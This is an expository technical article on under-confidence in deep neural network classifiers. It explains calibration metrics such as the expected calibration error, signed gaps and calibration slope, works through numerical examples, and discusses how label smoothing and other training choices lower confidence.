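# Under-confidence in deep neural networks: how it arises, how it differs from over-confidence, and what it costs

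## What it means for a network to be under-confident

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. A deep neural network, which runs its input through many layers of learned arithmetic, usually returns a probability along with its answer. The network is under-confident when its answers are right more often than those probabilities imply. Over-confidence is the opposite error, and researchers have given it most of their attention since 2017.

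The probability matters because people and other machines act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car's obstacle-detection network has low confidence about what is ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. In a hospital, a case should go to a doctor when the diagnosis network has low confidence. Both rules depend on the confidence being accurate.

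### From logits to confidence

For each class, the last layer of the network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

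Here z_k is the logit for class k and K is the number of classes. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

If a network assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to three classes, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network picks the first class with 67% confidence. Doubling every logit raises that confidence to 87%, and halving every logit lowers it, but the network still picks the first class. Confidence can therefore change a lot while accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, stays the same, so a very accurate network can still give poor probabilities.

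### What calibration requires

A network is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level of confidence:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Of all the answers the network gives with confidence p, a share p should be correct. For example, out of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. In their survey *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) reprint a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often it rained in each group. The higher probabilities were about ten percentage points too low, so the forecaster was, in today's terms, somewhat under-confident about rain. They also stress that a single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong. Only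 a long run of such forecasts can show whether 80% was the right number. Likewise, a network's under-confidence is a property of a set of answers, and anyone who reports it has to specify the set.

The condition above applies only to the class the network chose. Silva Filho and colleagues call it confidence calibration and note that it is the weakest of three definitions in use. Classwise calibration requires the probabilities for each class, taken separately, to match how often that class occurs. Multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Confidence calibration is still the natural definition here, since under-confidence concerns how far to trust the answer given.

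To check whether a network is under-confident, researchers draw a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, say ten bins of equal width, then compute the average confidence and the accuracy within each bin and plot accuracy against confidence. A calibrated network produces points on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean under-confidence, and points below it mean over-confidence. Bins are needed because confidence is continuous and almost no two answers share the same value. Very wide bins hide real miscalibration by averaging over it, and very narrow ones hold too few answers to give a stable accuracy. The plot also doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of cases.

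### The two errors

Under-confidence is confidence below accuracy on a stated set of cases. Over-confidence is confidence above accuracy.

Suppose a network gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 90 of them are right. Its signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 70 − 90 = −20 percentage points, which puts it 20 points above the diagonal on a reliability diagram. This gap is unlikely to be luck. If each answer had a 70% chance of being right, the number correct would typically differ from 70 by about 4.6, and 90 is more than four times that far away. Nine right out of ten would give the same accuracy but little evidence of under-confidence.

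A network can be under-confident even when its confidence is high, for example if it is 95% confident and right 99% of the time. A network that is 40% confident but right only 30% of the time is over-confident, even though its confidence is low.

Real gaps can be as large as the one in the invented example. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a test of Laya, a published model that attaches probabilities to its assessments. Mean confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767, a gap of about −21 points, and accuracy exceeded mean confidence in every bin that held any answers. The model's documentation had led users to expect over-confidence. Part of the explanation may be that the model's settings on this benchmark divided its logits by numbers between 1.25 and 1.98, which lowers confidence. The study did not test whether the undivided logits would have been over-confident,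 leaving that for a later experiment.

Silva Filho and colleagues gave a cleaner demonstration using two artificial classifiers for a two-class problem in which each input is a single number x. Both predict the positive class when x is above zero, so they give the same answers and have the same accuracy. They differ only in how fast the probability of the predicted class rises as x moves away from zero. At x = 50, the slower one gives the positive class a probability of 62% and the faster one 92%. On these data, the slower one is under-confident and the faster one is over-confident.

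Many two-class diagrams, including those in this survey, plot the probability of one fixed class instead of the probability of the chosen answer. In these diagrams, an under-confident network's points fall below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, because its probabilities are all too close to 0.5. When the same predictions are plotted by confidence in the chosen answer, the points lie above the diagonal.

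A single network can be both under-confident and over-confident, at different predicted probabilities. The survey's third example is a small neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 points from the same artificial problem. It was under-confident where it gave the positive class a probability below 0.1 or above 0.65, and mostly over-confident in between. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, allows for this by defining both terms for regions of the diagram, and only by extension for a whole model.

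Calling a whole model under-confident can be misleading, because a model can be under-confident at some confidence levels and over-confident at others. For example, a model might give 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 75 are right, and another 100 at 95%, of which 80 are right. It is under-confident by 15 points on the first group and over-confident by 15 on the second. Mean confidence and accuracy over all 200 answers are both 77.5%, so the overall signed gap is zero despite the substantial errors in both groups.

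Over- and under-confidence can also cancel within a single bin, where a reliability diagram cannot show it. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) made artificial data with three groups of inputs. The model's probabilities were correct for the first group, but the true logit was 1 higher than the model's in the second and 1 lower in the third. At 70% confidence, the model is therefore right 70% of the time in the first group, about 86% in the second and about 46% in the third. If the groups are the same size, its average accuracy is about 67%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. They also tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found such mixtures in many settings, though some pairings of model and benchmark showed mostly a uniform error. A clean reliability diagram is therefore good evidence that a model is calibrated on average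 at each confidence level, but weak evidence that it is calibrated on any particular kind of input.

### Low accuracy and justified doubt

Accuracy and calibration are separate, so a network with low confidence may be inaccurate rather than under-confident. A network that is right 40% of the time and gives 40% confidence is poor at its task but perfectly calibrated. Valdenegro-Toro notes that, in the extreme case, a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has no calibration error, even though its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. Correcting under-confidence therefore does not necessarily make confidence informative.

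Low confidence can be justified when the input is ambiguous. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) separates model uncertainty from data uncertainty. Model uncertainty comes from shortcomings in the network or its training, and a better network would reduce it. Data uncertainty comes from inputs that do not contain enough information to determine the class, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog. If a network gives 60% confidence on such photographs and is right on 60% of them, its confidence matches its accuracy and needs no correction.

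When several people label the same item and disagree, datasets usually keep only the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that, when scored against such labels, even a classifier that cannot be improved is badly under-confident by the standard definition. The paper uses ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people judged how the second sentence relates to the first, for instance whether it follows from it. The ideal classifier reports the share of people who chose each label, so if 60 of the 100 chose "follows", it gives that label 60%. Its top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. Yet its average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model. With accuracy at 100%, a gap of 0.25 means that its mean confidence is 75%.

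The size of that gap is partly due to the choice of data, since ChaosNLI consists of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But the mechanism is general, and correcting a network wrongly diagnosed as under-confident makes its calibration worse. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on artificial data with one ambiguous region, where 70% of hypothetical experts would choose one label and 30% another. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by a single number T fitted on held-out data. When fitted to majority labels, T was 0.62, and a value below 1 raises confidence. The average gap measured against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the gap measured against labels drawn from the experts' actual spread of opinion rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, with the remaining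 error concentrated in the ambiguous region.

The right standard for judging a network's confidence depends on the task. When the category itself is fuzzy, as with the meaning of a sentence, the spread of human judgements is about as close to the truth as one can get. Dermatologists may also disagree about a picture of a skin lesion, but a biopsy can settle whether it is malignant. The sensible target is then how often lesions that look like this one prove malignant, which may differ from the share of dermatologists who call it malignant. In either case, a finding of under-confidence based on majority labels is suspect until someone has checked how much the labellers disagreed.

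### How over-confidence became the standard problem

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of networks, which had by then become far deeper and more accurate.

The best-known comparison in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, got 44.9% of the test images wrong, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet, a modern design with 110 layers, got 27.8% wrong, but its confidence was far above its accuracy. The average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.9 percentage points for LeNet and 16.5 for ResNet.

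Guo and colleagues tied the change to greater depth and width, to batch normalization, which steadies training, and to weaker use of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have proved causation, but they offered a plausible mechanism. Training minimises a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident about them. That extra confidence is not matched by higher accuracy on new examples, where some of the network's answers are wrong.

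The finding revived interest in calibration across machine learning but focused it on over-confidence. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, complain that earlier studies dealt with over-confidence alone. This focus persists. Tao and colleagues introduce temperature scaling as dividing the logits by a number above 1, which lowers confidence, although their own toy experiment produced 0.62, which raises it. The over-confidence that Guo and colleagues found in 2017 resulted from how people built and trained networks at the time. It is not inherent to neural networks, since LeNet, an older network in the same comparison, was well calibrated. Building and training have changed since, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report several recent image networks that are under-confident.

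### Four tests for a separate failure

One could argue that under-confidence needs no theory of its own. If logits are simply too large or too small, the two errors are opposite ends of a single scale, and adjusting one parameter corrects either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) comes close to this position, treating over- and under-confidence as a bias that temperature scaling removes so that researchers can compare what remains. Ao and colleagues disagree, arguing that the usual metrics conceal under-confidence and that remedies designed for over-confidence can make it worse.

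Four tests help to decide between these views. They are independent of one another, so under-confidence might pass some and fail others.

1. Does it have its own causes? If every case comes from the mechanism behind over-confidence running weakly or in reverse, the answer is no. A training method or design that lowers confidence by a route of its own would count in favour.

2. Does it need its own measurement? The question is whether the usual summary, the expected calibration error, can lead someone to a wrong decision because it averages absolute gaps and so drops their sign.

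3. Does it do its own harm? Valdenegro-Toro ranks over-confidence as the worst case and under-confidence as "second-to-worst", since a low number misleads people but does not give them a false sense of security. A smaller dose of the same harm would not pass this test. The harm has to be of a different kind, or fall on different people.

4. Does it need its own correction? If fitting one temperature repairs both errors equally well, under-confidence fails here. It passes if the common remedies for over-confidence leave it in place or deepen it, or if raising confidence carries risks that lowering it does not.

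## How to measure the direction of the error

Most papers reduce a reliability diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which Valdenegro-Toro describes as the metric that publications usually report. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin counting in proportion to the answers it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|, summed over all bins b

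Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and conf_b and acc_b are the bin's mean confidence and accuracy. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a gap of −15 points counts the same as a gap of +15.

Suppose two models give identical answers to 100 questions, 60 of them hard and 40 easier. They differ only in their confidence:

| Questions | Accuracy | Model U: confidence | Model U: gap | Model O: confidence | Model O: gap |
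|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hard | 70% | 55% | −15 points | 85% | +15 points |
| 40 easier | 85% | 75% | −10 points | 95% | +10 points |

Both models have an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, even though Model U's confidence is too low and Model O's is too high.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, so someone relying on it alone can easily correct the model in the wrong direction. Laya, an under-confident assessment model, had a published ECE of 0.213, which *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* reproduced almost exactly. Laya's shipped settings lower its confidence. The study fitted a single temperature on half of the test cases and got 0.469, which raises confidence. This reduced ECE on the other half from 0.204 to 0.037. Someone who saw only the 0.213 and assumed the usual over-confidence would have lowered confidence further and made the error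 worse.

### Keeping the sign

The obvious repair is to drop the absolute value. Ao and colleagues call the result the miscalibration score (MCS):

MCS = Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)

Model U's miscalibration score is −0.13 and Model O's is +0.13. This score equals the signed gap, so it can be computed without bins. Multiplying a bin's mean confidence by its number of answers gives the sum of the confidences in that bin, so adding these sums across all bins and dividing by N gives the mean confidence over all answers. The same calculation with each bin's accuracy gives the overall accuracy.

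Other researchers have arrived at the same quantity under other names. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits an "expected signed calibration error" to Verhaeghe and colleagues, who proposed it for models that detect an irregular heartbeat. The sign convention varies, so readers need to know which one applies to tell whether a "signed ECE of 0.05" means over-confidence or under-confidence. A positive value means over-confidence for Ao and colleagues and in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021), which defines the direction separately at each confidence level. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) and *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) subtract confidence from accuracy, so a positive value means under-confidence.

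### When opposite errors cancel

A model like the one described earlier, which is under-confident by 15 points on half of its answers and over-confident by 15 on the other half, has an ECE of 0.15 but a miscalibration score of zero. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that the overall score shows the trend of the error and not its magnitude. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* always reports the signed and unsigned scores together for this reason.

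The pair contains more information than it may seem to. Let the over-confident part be the weighted sum of the gaps in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and the under-confident part the same sum, taken as a positive number, for bins where it falls short. ECE is the sum of the two parts and the miscalibration score is their difference, so:

under-confident part = (ECE − MCS) / 2

over-confident part = (ECE + MCS) / 2

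In the example, both parts are 0.075. For Laya, the over-confident part is zero because accuracy exceeded confidence in every bin that held answers. This also explains why the study found the same ECE, 0.21423, with 10, 15 or 20 bins of equal width and with bins holding equal numbers of answers. When the gaps in all bins have the same sign, ECE equals the size of the overall signed gap, regardless of how the bins are drawn.

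The same arithmetic can be applied to JEV, a commercial service that the benchmark's maintainers tested on the same questions. They reported an ECE of 0.144 and a signed gap of +0.023, and described JEV as over-confident. Those figures imply an over-confident part of about 0.084 and an under-confident part of about 0.061. JEV is over-confident on balance, but a large share of its calibration error comes from under-confidence.

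Splitting the answers by something other than confidence can reveal more errors that cancel each other out. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives an example in which the signed gap over all questions was +0.027, small enough to ignore. That gap was the sum of over-confident and under-confident contributions from different types of question, one as large as +0.057. Among questions with eleven or more options, the 240 answers with confidence above 80% were over-confident by 23 points. Lowering the model's confidence on every question would help with those questions but make the under-confident types worse.

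Some metrics count errors in only one direction. The Overconfidence Error, which *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) lists among the common measures, adds up errors only from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Model U would score zero on it, the same as a perfectly calibrated model. The metric suits someone concerned only with over-confidence, but it is not a general measure of calibration.

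Signed and unsigned scores share another limitation. *Beyond ECE* (2026) objects that a five-point gap counts the same at 55% confidence as at 95%, though the consequences are very different. A network that is 95% confident can be under-confident by at most 5 points, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it can be over-confident by as much as 95. If it is right 99% of the time, it makes only a fifth as many errors as its confidence implies, yet the gap is 4 points. An average in percentage points will make this kind of under-confidence look negligible even when it is not.

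Measuring under-confidence takes more than ECE, which can be misleading on its own. Adding the signed gap is enough to fix this, and the signed gap measures over-confidence just as well, so under-confidence doesn't need a separate metric.

### Bins and sample size

Chance alone gives a calibrated network a positive ECE. Suppose such a network gives 1,500 answers, all with confidence close to 80%, sorted into 15 bins of 100. In a typical bin, the number of correct answers will be about three above or below 80. The ECE averages the absolute values of these differences, so they don't cancel, and it comes out at about 0.03. With 30 bins of 50, it would be about 0.045. The signed gap over all 1,500 answers has a typical error of about 0.01 and is as likely to fall below zero as above.

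Splitting ECE into an over-confident part and an under-confident part does not remove this noise. For the calibrated network, each part would be roughly 0.015, although the network has neither error. A small under-confident part is therefore evidence of under-confidence only if it exceeds what chance would produce.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets opposite errors cancel inside each bin. With a single bin, ECE is the size of the signed gap. Splitting a bin in two can raise ECE but never lower it, so two papers that use different bins may report different errors for the same network. ECE also depends on where the bins are placed. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) describes bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of answers. It reports that almost all confidences on easy image sets lie close to 100%, so most equal-width bins are nearly empty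 and one bin largely determines the ECE.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much these problems matter. They took the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers and drew new labels from probabilities they had chosen, so they knew the true calibration error. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high in 88% of the draws, and its median was 1.33 times the true value. Bins with equal numbers of answers were somewhat more accurate, giving an ECE that was too high in 75% of the draws, with a median of 1.21 times the true value. Most of these classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and noise distorts ECE most when the true error is small. The distortion would be far smaller for a network with an error of 0.2.

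Their own estimator avoids bins. It fits a correction on four fifths of the data and uses it to estimate, for each case in the remaining fifth, whether the stated probability is too high or too low. It then compares the stated probabilities with the actual outcomes, counting differences in the estimated direction as positive and the rest as negative. Getting the direction wrong lowers the total, so the result tends to be too small, and its median was 0.84 times the true error. The method also estimates over-confidence and under-confidence separately. On artificial data with only over-confident predictions, it found no under-confidence, and on evenly mixed data it divided the error evenly. For more than two classes, it applies the same split to the chosen answer.

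No choice of estimator corrects for answers that are not independent. Laya's benchmark asks five questions about each case, so one confusing case can produce five errors. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* therefore resampled whole cases to compute its confidence intervals. The resulting interval for accuracy was about 1.19 times as wide as one computed as if every answer were independent.

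### Why grouping by the true label misleads

A network may be under-confident about some classes and over-confident about others. To find out, Ao and colleagues compute their score separately for each class k, as mean confidence minus accuracy over the test cases whose true label is k. This method gives wrong results even for a perfectly calibrated model.

Suppose class A makes up 80% of cases and class B the other 20%, and a model always answers A with 80% confidence. It is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. On the cases that are truly A, its confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 1, so its class-wise score, confidence minus accuracy, is −0.2. On the cases that are truly B, its accuracy is 0, so the score is +0.8. The model therefore counts as under-confident on A and badly over-confident on B.

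The true label is unknown when the model states its confidence, and grouping cases by it sorts them partly by whether the model turned out to be right. In this example it does so completely, since every A case is a correct answer and every B case a wrong one. To pass such a test, the model would have to state 100% confidence whenever it is right and 0% whenever it is wrong, which it cannot do without knowing the true label. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction for medical tests. The share of sick patients whom a test flags conditions "on the future", whereas the share of flagged patients who are sick conditions on what the doctor knows at the time.

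Class-wise scores can be nonzero for a perfectly calibrated model even when the classes are the same size. Suppose 100 cases are split evenly between classes A and B. The model answers A on 75 cases with 60% confidence and is right on 45. It answers B on the other 25 with 80% confidence and is right on 20. For both answers, its confidence equals its accuracy. But on the 50 true A cases, its mean confidence is 0.62 and its accuracy is 0.90, and on the 50 true B cases, its mean confidence is 0.68 and its accuracy is 0.40. The class-wise scores, confidence minus accuracy, are therefore −0.28 and +0.28.

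Grouping cases by predicted class removes the false alarm in both examples. In the first example there is only one group, and its gap is zero. In the second, the model is right on 60% of the cases it calls A, at 60% confidence, and on 80% of those it calls B, at 80% confidence. However, if a model never answers B, this grouping cannot show whether its probabilities for B are accurate. The classwise ECE that Vasilev and D'yakonov describe can, because it groups cases by predicted probability. It compares the probability the model gave to B with how often B occurred across all cases, including those where the model chose another class. In the first example both are 20%. With a thousand classes this becomes hard to interpret, and a probability that is too low for B does not by itself mean low confidence in the answer given. Grouping by predicted class is usually the better way to measure the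 direction of the error.

Ao and colleagues combine their class-wise scores into a weighted version. It first multiplies each class's score by that class's share of the cases, then adds up the positive and negative results separately:

S⁺ = Σ (n_k / N) × MCS_k, over classes with a positive score

S⁻ = Σ (n_k / N) × MCS_k, over classes with a negative score

weighted MCS = (K⁺ / K) × S⁺ + (K⁻ / K) × S⁻

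K⁺ and K⁻ are the numbers of over- and under-confident classes, and K is the total. Without the fractions in the last line, the sum would be the ordinary signed gap. The fractions mean that the direction can depend on how many classes are over- or under-confident. If class B from the first example is split into two classes, B and C, each with 10% of the cases, the model still always answers A with 80% confidence and is still perfectly calibrated. S⁻ is −0.16 and S⁺ is +0.16, but two of the three classes are over-confident, so the weighted score is +0.05 and the model appears over-confident.

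This also happens with real networks. Ao and colleagues tested the image network ConvNeXt on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. By their class-wise score, 59.8% of the classes were under-confident by an average of 5.9 points, and 40.2% were over-confident by an average of 9.3 points. Since the classes are about equally common, the signed gap is roughly +0.2 points. The published weighted score was negative.

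The problem weakens their argument that temperature scaling over-corrects, which they base on finding more than half of the classes under-confident after scaling. For ViT, another image network, the share was 61%, but its ECE after scaling was only 0.9%, and the class averages imply a signed gap of about −0.4 points. A calibrated network that is more accurate on some classes than others would produce much the same pattern. There may also be real calibration errors in particular classes, but grouping by true label cannot separate them from differences in difficulty. The evidence that many networks are under-confident overall does not depend on this score, because the signed gap shows it without grouping.

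*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) defines over-confidence as the average confidence on wrong answers and under-confidence as the average uncertainty, one minus confidence, on right ones. Neither value alone gives the direction of the error, because both can be above zero for a calibrated network. If such a network is always 80% confident, its over-confidence is 0.8 and its under-confidence is 0.2. The signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, equals over-confidence times the error rate minus under-confidence times the accuracy. For this network, it is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

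### The calibration slope

Medical statisticians have long had a measure with a direction built in. They typically predict a single event, such as whether a tumour is malignant, and convert each predicted risk p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They then fit a line that best predicts the real outcomes:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope, b, is ideally 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. If the slope is 2 and the intercept, a, is zero, the true odds are the square of the stated odds. A stated probability of 60% then corresponds to a true probability of 69%, 80% to 94%, and 20% to 6%. The predictions are all too close to 50%, which is the two-class form of under-confidence. For a two-class network,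 a slope of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

The slope measures the spread of the predicted risks, while the calibration intercept measures whether they are too low or too high on average. The intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it is positive when predicted risks are too low. A model that underestimates risk is not necessarily under-confident. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted, but its slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. Because its predicted risks are too low nearly everywhere, the model tends to be under-confident when it classifies a tumour as malignant and over-confident when it classifies one as benign.

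A model can be under-confident even when its average predicted risk is correct. If it gives half the patients a risk of 40% and the other half 60%, and the true rates are 20% and 80%, both averages are 50%. But its calibration slope is 3.4, and its confidence in the more likely outcome is 20 points too low.

These signs are easy to confuse. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an intercept of −1.83 and interprets it as underestimated risk, but by the usual convention a negative intercept means overestimated risk. The study's ECE of 0.341 also points to overestimation, assuming it compares predicted risks with outcomes. Only 23 of the 160 patients (14%) had the condition, so underestimates could add at most 0.144 to the ECE. If risks were too low on average, overestimates would add no more than underestimates, and the ECE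 could not exceed 0.29. The slope was 0.56, but its interval ran from 0.11 to 1.09, so the predictions could be far too extreme or slightly too moderate. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.

The calibration slope describes a straight-line fit, so even a precise estimate can miss errors that change direction across the range of predictions. A model that is too moderate in one range and too extreme in another can have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 and still be miscalibrated almost everywhere. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

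### What a calibration report should contain

An evaluation should report at least mean confidence and accuracy as separate numbers, so that readers can work out the signed gap without being confused by a sign convention. If it also reports the ECE on the same answers, with the number and type of bins, readers can calculate the over-confident and under-confident parts of the ECE. Each figure needs an interval, obtained by resampling whole cases if several answers belong to the same case.

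The reliability diagram should include uncertainty intervals and the number of answers in each bin. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues regard such plots as the key tool for assessing calibration, because they show mixed errors that don't show up in summary measures. Any breakdown should use groups that someone could form before learning the right answer, such as predicted class, type of question or hospital. For two-class risk models, the report should also include the calibration slope and intercept.

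Researchers also have to specify how they computed confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small language models on multiple-choice and other classification tasks, and found that one choice about how to normalise the probabilities shifted ECE by 0.149 on average. Such a choice can even reverse the direction of the error. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on the answer "B", 10% on the other valid letters and 30% on words that are not answers. Its confidence in B is 60% if one counts everything and 86% if one counts only the valid letters. If such answers are right 75% of the time, the model is under-confident by 15 points on the first definition and over-confident by 11 on the second.

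## Training targets and losses that lower confidence

A network learns its probabilities by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from a target. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the network gives the correct probabilities, although in practice networks trained with it tend to become over-confident. Label smoothing and focal loss are lowest at less confident probabilities, so even a network that minimised them perfectly would be under-confident. Mixup and adversarial training lower confidence mainly by making the training inputs harder than those the network is used on.

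### The ideal solution of cross-entropy

For one training example, cross-entropy is −log q_y, where q_y is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. It is zero when that probability is 100% and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose that, among images the network cannot tell apart, 70% belong to class A and 30% to class B. If the network gives A a probability of q, its average loss on these images is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.611, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. More generally, if class k has true probability η_k for a given input and the network gives it probability q_k, the average loss is −Σ η_k log q_k. This loss exceeds its lowest possible value by Σ η_k log(η_k / q_k), which is zero only when q_k = η_k for every class.

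*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) defines a strictly proper loss as one that is minimized if and only if the estimated probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so with unlimited data and perfect training it would produce a calibrated network.

A real training set is finite and usually contains each image once, with one label. On those images alone, the loss is lowest when the network assigns 100% probability to each image's label. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this would take an infinitely large logit for the labelled class. A network large enough to memorise its training labels keeps moving towards 100% as it trains.

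*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) followed this process in a network trained to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 images repeated 100 times each. Early in training, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although it misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later, its training error approached zero and it gave nearly every image very high confidence. Its ECE on the training images also approached zero, because it classified them correctly, but its ECE on the test images rose until it was close to the test error rate. A network that received new images on every pass stayed well calibrated.

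They propose, based on experiments with several designs, that the difference in ECE between test and training data is at most the difference in error rate. They observed this pattern but did not prove it, and they say it does not hold universally. It fits the explanation that Guo and colleagues gave for over-confidence, since the confidence a network learns on its training images is still justified on new images if it classifies both equally well.

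Cross-entropy can also leave a network under-confident if training stops too soon. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tracked a VGG-16 network during training on CIFAR-100 and found that it began under-confident and ended over-confident. Its accuracy levelled off while its confidence kept rising.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all the others. Label smoothing takes a share ε away from the label and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

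target_k = (1 − ε) × [1 if k is the label, 0 otherwise] + ε / K

With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for every other class. An ε of 0.1 is common, and *probly* (2026) still uses it in a benchmark of uncertainty methods.

To find the ideal solution, consider all cases with the same input. Class k is the label in a share η_k of them, so its average target is (1 − ε)η_k + ε/K. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the average targets, which gives:

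q_k = (1 − ε)η_k + ε / K

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, derive the same result. The class with the highest true probability still comes first, so the ideal network gives the same answers as before. Its confidence differs from the true probability η of its answer by −ε(η − 1/K). For ε = 0.1 and ten classes:

| True probability of the answer | Ideal confidence after smoothing | Signed gap |
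|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | −9 points |
| 80% | 73% | −7 points |
| 50% | 46% | −4 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The network is most under-confident on the easiest cases. With 1,000 classes, it would give a certain answer 90.01%.

*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) shows that replacing some labels at random with wrong ones produces the same average targets as label smoothing. For ε = 0.1 and ten classes, 9% of the labels would have to be wrong. A network trained on these labels would be correct to give its predicted label a probability of 91%. It becomes under-confident only when tested on labels without those errors.

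Smoothing also limits the logits. *Bag of Tricks* calculates that, with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the ideal logit of the correct class is about 9.1 above the others, whereas without smoothing the gap would be infinite. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) describes smoothing as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the distance between the network's probabilities and an even split among the classes. A related method, the confidence penalty, measures that distance in the other direction.

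Some softened targets leave confident answers unchanged. *probly* also includes label relaxation, which sets the loss to zero whenever the network gives the label a probability of at least 1 − α, or 90% in that benchmark. Smoothing would pull a correct 97% down towards 91%, while label relaxation would push it neither down nor up.

If a network had reached the ideal solution, anyone who knew ε could recover the true probability as η = (q − ε/K) / (1 − ε). A single temperature cannot do this exactly, because the temperature needed depends on the true probability. In a two-class problem with ε = 0.1, the network would assign 77% to an answer with a true probability of 80%, and a temperature of 0.87 would correct it. It would assign 94.1% to an answer with a true probability of 99%, which needs a temperature of 0.60.

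In *Wisdom of Committees*, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) found that the image and video models they tested, including the widely used EfficientNet and ResNet models, were often slightly under-confident. They conjectured that label smoothing was the cause but did not train the same models without it. The conjecture is plausible, since Xia and colleagues note that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers often use it without mentioning it.

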